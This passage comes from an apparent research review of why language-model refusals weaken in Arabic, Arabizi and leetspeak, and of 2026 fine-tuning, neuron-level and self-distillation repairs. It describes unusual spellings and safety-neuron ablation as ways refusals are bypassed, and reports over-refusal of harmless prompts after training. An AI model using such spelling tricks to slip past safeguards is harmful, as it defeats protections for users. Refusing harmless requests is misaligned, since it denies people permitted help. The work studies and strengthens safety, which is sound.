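Even a reliable drop in refusals wouldn't show that finer splitting caused it, because romanising Arabic also changes the script and puts the text in a form the model has seen far less often. Both studies converted formal Arabic mechanically, while people mostly use Arabizi to write dialect, so the test sentences may have been less familiar to the models than real messages.

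Unfamiliar spelling can weaken refusals in English too. Al Ghanim and colleagues also tested leetspeak, an English spelling that replaces some letters with digits. GPT-4's direct refusals fell from 99.0% to 63.3%, and its unsafe answers rose from 0.4% to 3.5%, the same rate as in Arabizi. English has more training text and safety data than any other language, so neither scarce Arabic data nor Arabic grammar can explain this drop. But leetspeak, like Arabizi, is both more finely split and rarer than standard spelling, so this result doesn't separate the two explanations.

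### Experiments that would isolate splitting

Adding vowel marks is a cleaner test than romanising because it more than doubles the number of tokens but keeps the language, script and words the same. Researchers could give a model the same Arabic requests with and without the marks. If splitting weakens refusals, the model should comply with more harmful requests when the marks are present. The test also needs harmless requests, because a model that understands less may start refusing those too.

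Adding diacritics to Arabic text changes more than how it is split into tokens. The marks may be rare in a model's training data. They also remove ambiguity, which could make a harmful request easier to recognize and offset some of the damage from finer splitting. A native speaker would have to check any marks that a program added.

With open models, researchers could avoid these problems by leaving the text unchanged and moving only the token boundaries, as Busigin and Pinter did with English words. They would split the word that carries the harmful meaning more finely in one version of each request, and split a neutral word into the same number of pieces in another. Both versions should weaken refusals equally if unusual tokens merely make the text look odd, but the first should weaken them more if splitting obscures the harmful word's meaning.

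Researchers could also do the opposite and reduce splitting. They could add whole-word tokens to a finished model, as Mehta and colleagues did, for Arabic words that often appear in harmful requests. This would add no refusal examples, so if the model then refused more harmful requests but not more harmless ones, a lack of Arabic safety data couldn't explain the improvement.

All of these experiments need a sensitive measure, because models already refuse most harmful Arabic requests. Llama answered only about 35 of the 572 that Wang and colleagues tested, so a doubling would be obvious, but a rise of one or two percentage points could easily be chance. The probability of a refusal token at the start of the reply would reveal smaller changes, since it can fall without the reply changing. Researchers should also record each request's score along the harmfulness direction at its last token.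 If finer splitting lowered that score, the model would be recognizing less of the harm, but if refusals fell while the score held steady, the problem would arise in a later step.

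## What do successful repairs show about the cause?

Four studies published in 2026 made models refuse more harmful requests in Arabic or other non-English languages, and none changed a tokenizer. A repair can help test a cause, because researchers change one part of a model's training and see whether refusals return. But the result can mislead if the model refuses more harmful requests only because it now refuses more of everything, or if extra training makes up for a weakness without removing its cause.

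### Training on Arabic refusals and helpful answers

Zbib and colleagues ran the most extensive Arabic experiment, with 130 training runs on five models. The training data paired translated harmful requests with refusals and ordinary Arabic requests with helpful answers. Refusals made up 5% to 30% of the examples, and training updated all of a model's weights. The researchers tested the trained models on the same 12,077 AraSafe prompts that they scored along the refusal directions. Of these prompts, 1,254 were harmful, and none were used in training.

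The best mixture depended on the model. On ALLaM, cutting the share of refusals in the mixture from 30% to 5% lowered benign refusal from 28.1% to 17.7% and barely reduced refusal of harmful prompts, from 94.7% to 92.4%. With the same 5% mixture, Fanar refused only 79.0% of harmful prompts. For each model, Zbib and colleagues selected the run with the least benign refusal among those that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts. The selected mixture had 20% refusals for Fanar and 5% for the other models.

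| Model | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2% | 92.3% | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| Fanar 9B | 74.7% | 90.0% | 28.8% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6% | 92.8% | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.1% | 92.8% | 9.5% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 92.4% | 8.3% | 18.6% |

All five models ended up refusing 90% to 93% of harmful prompts. Refusal of benign prompts fell on ALLaM and Fanar but roughly doubled on Llama and the two Qwen models. The researchers chose these runs by their AraSafe scores, which may make the results look slightly better than they are. When they repeated the selected runs with two other random seeds, the rates varied by about a percentage point or less, though Fanar's average for harmful prompts was 89.95%, just under the target.

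### Better judgement or more caution?

Signal detection theory can show whether training improved a model's judgement or only made it more cautious. The model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts are used to calculate how far apart its scores for the two kinds of prompt are, in standard deviations. If training only lowers the score at which the model refuses, both rates rise and this separation stays the same. If that were all training had done to Llama, it would have refused about 27% of harmless prompts when it refused 92.8% of harmful ones. It refused 22% of harmless prompts, so its judgement improved slightly and its caution increased a lot.

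| Model | Separation, before | Separation, after | Harmless refused if only caution had changed | Harmless refused, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 2.0 | 2.4 | 30% | 16.5% |
| Fanar 9B | 1.2 | 2.4 | 52% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1 | 2.2 | 27% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 34% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.9 | 2.3 | 32% | 18.6% |

Fanar gained by far the most. Llama's gain of about 0.15 barely exceeds its margin of error of about 0.14. The Qwen models became better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, but also much more cautious. Counting only refusals of harmful prompts would have made the whole rise look like better safety.

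The separation values in this table are probably too high. Errors by Qwen3Guard, the automatic judge, widened the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, whereas random labelling errors would have narrowed it. On a balanced part of the sample that people checked, Qwen3Guard counted refusals for 82.0% of harmful prompts and 16.7% of harmless ones. People counted 76.7% and 23.3%, which reduces the separation from 1.9 to 1.5. If the judge made similar errors before and after training, the gains are more reliable than the separation values themselves.

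The measure also assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. Zbib and colleagues' runs that trained models only on refusals offer a check, because such training should mainly make the models more cautious. After five steps, or 160 examples, ALLaM refused 92.3% of harmful prompts, up from 86.0%, and 30.0% of harmless ones, up from 19.3%. Its separation stayed at 1.95, Llama's at 2.1 and Fanar's at 1.2. By the tenth step, all three models refused at least 96% of harmless prompts.

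The Qwen models responded differently to the same training. After ten steps, or 320 refusals, Qwen2.5 7B refused 92.0% of harmful prompts and 18.4% of harmless ones, almost the same rates as with the full mixture. Its separation rose from 1.9 to 2.3 with no helpful examples. Since it improved this much from so few examples, the model probably already had most of what it needed to recognize harm in Arabic. But training had to stop there, because by the thirtieth step the model was refusing 85% of harmless prompts.

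More Arabic data did not increase separation. After the mixed training, Zbib and colleagues applied direct preference optimization to four of the models, using 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless Arabic prompts. Separation barely changed on Llama and Qwen2.5 7B, and it fell from 2.4 to 2.2 on ALLaM and from 2.2 to 2.0 on Qwen2.5 3B. Llama became more cautious, and the other three became less cautious.

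### Weak carry-over to Arabizi

The harmful training requests were all in Modern Standard Arabic. To see how far the repair spread, Zbib and colleagues gave the trained models 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts in Arabizi.

| Model | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after | Separation, before | Separation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
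| ALLaM 7B | 70.0% | 74.8% | 45.0% | 43.3% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Fanar 9B | 43.8% | 53.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.8% | 88.6% | 49.6% | 57.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.9% | 34.8% | 14.6% | 19.6% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 43.3% | 8.3% | 11.2% | 0.9 | 1.0 |

After training, every model refused more harmful Arabizi prompts, but none refused 90% of them, and three refused fewer than 55%. Llama came closest to 90%, mostly because it refused more than half of all prompts, harmful or not. The measurements are rough. GPT-4o mini wrote the Arabizi versions. Annotators checked 30 of them and found that six were understandable but unnatural and two were invalid or had changed meaning. The judge's labels matched human labels on only 77.5% of the Arabizi replies.

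The scarcity explanation predicts this pattern, since the models were not trained on harmful requests in Arabizi. But a model that reads Arabizi poorly would also fail to apply what it had learned, and Arabizi changes the tokens as well as the spelling. Zbib and colleagues consider the translated training data a plausible contributor but say an experiment with native Arabizi examples is needed to confirm it.

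### Training a small set of neurons

In *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues, who are not the Stanford team, looked for the parts of a model that produce refusals in each language. They did not test Arabic. Their languages were English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. By a neuron they mean one row or column in the weight matrices of an attention step. They switched neurons off and measured how far the model's output moved:

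importance of a neuron = average distance between the output with it and the output without it

In the study, a language's safety neurons are the 3% of neurons in each layer that matter most for 802 harmful prompts, excluding any that also rank in the top 3% for 1,000 ordinary prompts. The ones a language has in common with English are its shared safety neurons, which make up less than 0.3% of the model's neurons.

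Switching off all of a language's safety neurons made Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B answer more harmful requests. The share they answered rose by 26 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model and test set. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it by less than three points. Switching off only the safety neurons shared with English raised it by 6 to 12 points. Zhang, Xie and colleagues call this effect comparable to the first, but it is only a sixth to just over a third as large. Most of the full effect therefore seems to involve neurons that a language does not share with English. Many languages could still have a common refusal direction, because different neurons can push activations the same way.

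The researchers then trained only the English safety neurons, which hold 0.51% to 0.57% of a model's weights, on the 802 harmful prompts and their refusals in English and other languages. For comparison, they trained the same number of random neurons. They also tried training on the English examples alone. The table shows the share of MultiJail requests that the models answered, averaged over the seven languages.

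| Model | Before | English examples only | Random neurons, several languages | Safety neurons, several languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 23.5% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.9% | 21.7% | 19.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 11.0% | 13.1% | 2.2% |

Training on English examples alone helped Llama, had no effect on Qwen and made Gemma worse. Refusals did not carry over reliably from English, and a stable repair needed examples in other languages. On Gemma and Llama, training random neurons on those examples achieved more than 60% of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from the data rather than from which neurons were trained. On Qwen, the choice of neurons accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

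However, a language did not need its own training examples to improve. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues left one language out of Llama's training and then tested the model in that language, compliance in Bengali fell from 66–73% to 13–15% across two test sets, and in Korean from about 30% to 4–8%. Examples in several languages seem to have taught the model something more general than how to refuse in each of them.

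Every example in this training paired a harmful request with a refusal, the kind of data that made Zbib and colleagues' models refuse nearly everything. The retrained models still answered ordinary questions, and their scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed close to their original levels. But exam questions seldom look dangerous, so these scores don't show whether the models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. The only evidence on that is a handful of sample replies, including a recipe for a dessert called a chocolate bomb. It is therefore unknown how much of the improvement came from a general increase in refusals.

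### Repairing refusals without written refusals

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained a model without giving it any refusals to copy. They used two copies of the same model. The student copy received only a harmful request in a language such as Arabic. The teacher copy, whose weights stayed fixed, also received the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in that language. Training moved the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

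Some tokens matter more than others, so the method gives each one a weight:

weight = teacher's certainty × (1 − probability the student gives the teacher's preferred token)

Suppose the teacher's certainty is 0.9 at the first word of a refusal, and the student gives that word a probability of 0.2. The weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. At a later word, where the teacher is equally certain but the student already gives a probability of 0.95, the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on the words where the student would depart from the teacher's refusal.

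The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table gives failures on Arabic requests from two test sets, MultiJail and PKU-SafeRLHF. A reply counts as a failure if it was unsafe, garbled or off topic. The ranges cover two versions of the method, one trained on the student's own replies and the other on the teacher's.

| Model and test set | Before | Fine-tuning on written refusals | Self-distillation |
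|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 12.7% | 3.8% | 1.9–3.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 13.4% | 9.2% | 1.8–2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, MultiJail | 11.4% | 11.1% | 1.3–1.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 8.4% | 0.6% | 0.6–1.0% |

Fine-tuning on written refusals worked less evenly, and it lowered Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.2 to 17.7. After self-distillation, the score was 46.6 or 48.2, depending on the version. Results also improved in languages outside the training set, with Llama's failures in Korean falling from 17.5% to less than 2%.

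The refusals in this experiment came from the models themselves, which is good evidence that they could already refuse in Arabic when they reasoned in English. But the teacher also had an English translation, so it did not have to recognize the harm in the Arabic. Qin and colleagues tested this by withholding the translation and keeping only the instruction to reason in English. Llama's average failure rate on MultiJail across ten languages still fell from 21.2% to 8.0%, compared with 2.0% when the teacher had both. The models could evidently recognize much of the harm without a translation.

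The method needs a model that already refuses well in English and can write in the other language. After training on the teacher's replies, Qwen3 still failed on 63.8% of Swahili requests, mostly because its replies were garbled or irrelevant; only 6.7% of replies were unsafe. Neither model has this problem in Arabic. The training included Arabic requests, so the result shows that written Arabic refusals were unnecessary but doesn't show that the method would work without any Arabic data.

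### A safety corpus in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues also used their templates to produce harmless requests with the same wording as harmful ones, for example by filling the slot for a weapon with a stage prop. The resulting corpus, MSafeTemp, has more than a million prompts in 44 languages, including Arabic. About 9% of their training mixture was refusals, another 9% was helpful answers to harmless look-alikes, and the rest was ordinary instructions. After training on this mixture, they applied direct preference optimization. The table shows how often three models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests before and after both training stages.

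| Model | English, before | English, after | Arabic, before | Arabic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 5.5% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1.3% | 0.3% | 34.6% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% | 0.2% | 10.3% | 1.7% |

Zbib and colleagues tested only Arabic, but these experiments also tested English, so they show whether the gap between the two closed. It shrank from 33 points to 3 on Olmo and from nearly 4 to almost nothing on Apertus. Llama had no real gap. Olmo and Llama trained on a sample of 400,000 examples, so if each language had an equal share, about 800 harmful Arabic requests were enough to nearly close Olmo's gap.

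As Olmo improved, it also refused more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Averaged across the non-English languages, its refusal rate on these requests rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after fine-tuning and fell only to 19.8% after preference optimization. In English it stayed at about 10%. If every safe reply to a harmful request counts as a refusal, Olmo's separation of harmful from harmless requests outside English was 2.7 both before training and after the two stages. On the same rough measure, Apertus rose from 2.5 to 3.7 and Llama from 2.7 to 3.7. Human reviewers judged only 65% of the supposedly harmless requests they checked to be harmless, so some of Olmo's extra refusals may have been reasonable.

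Languages left out of the corpus improved nearly as much as those in it. Llama's unsafe answers fell from 16.0% to 2.0% on average in the languages it was trained on, and from 16.0% to 2.1% in 16 others. Arabic was in the training data, so its result can't be used to test whether the improvement carries over to languages left out.

Neuwinger and colleagues trained Apertus from two starting points, the base model and the version its developers had already post-trained. After training, 1.5% of answers across languages were unsafe when they started from the base model, and 1.4% when they started from the post-trained version. The corpus could therefore build multilingual refusals almost as well in a model without safety training as in one that already had it.

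### What a repair can and cannot prove

Refusals improved while the tokenizers stayed the same, so the way a tokenizer splits Arabic does not make weak refusals inevitable. Llama 3's tokenizer splits Arabic much more finely than ALLaM's, yet after training, Zbib and colleagues' versions of the two models had separations of 2.2 and 2.4. Splitting may still account for part of that small difference. It may also have weakened refusals more before training, since fine-tuning could have taught the early layers to rebuild the words that matter most in harmful requests. An experiment that changes only the training data can't rule this out.

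Successful training on Arabic data also doesn't show that a shortage of such data caused the weakness. The examples may only have strengthened the link between Arabic requests and a refusal mechanism the models already had. Kompella and Mahajan's steering restored many refusals in Indian languages without any training, so a model that fails to refuse does not always have something left to learn.

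Some repairs were so small and quick that they suggest the models already had a mechanism for refusing harmful Arabic prompts. Qwen2.5 7B needed only 320 refusals, and self-distillation needed none from outside the model. Before fine-tuning, a threshold on each model's refusal direction separated AraSafe's harmful and harmless prompts by 2.2 to 2.5 standard deviations on every model except Fanar. After fine-tuning, the models' replies separated them by 2.2 to 2.4. Fine-tuning seems to have made the replies reflect a distinction that the activations already contained, though errors in the labels could also limit every method to a similar score. Fanar's replies rose to 2.4 even though its original direction separated the prompts by only 1.9, so it probably learned something about harm in Arabic that it had not represented well before.

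The Apertus result is a reason not to infer too much from a successful repair. If the same corpus works almost equally well on a base model, we can't tell from a good outcome whether the training used an existing refusal mechanism or built one. Base models may also have learned some refusal in pretraining, which makes the two even harder to separate.

Measuring activations before and after a repair would give a clearer answer. Researchers could compute the refusal direction from English requests in the original model, train the model on Arabic examples, and check whether harmful Arabic requests then score higher along that direction. If training strengthens an existing link between Arabic requests and the English direction, the scores should rise, and removing the direction should undo the repair. If training builds a separate Arabic route to refusal, the new refusals should remain after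 the direction is removed. Researchers could also test harmless requests. If their scores rise by the same amount, the model has only become more cautious.
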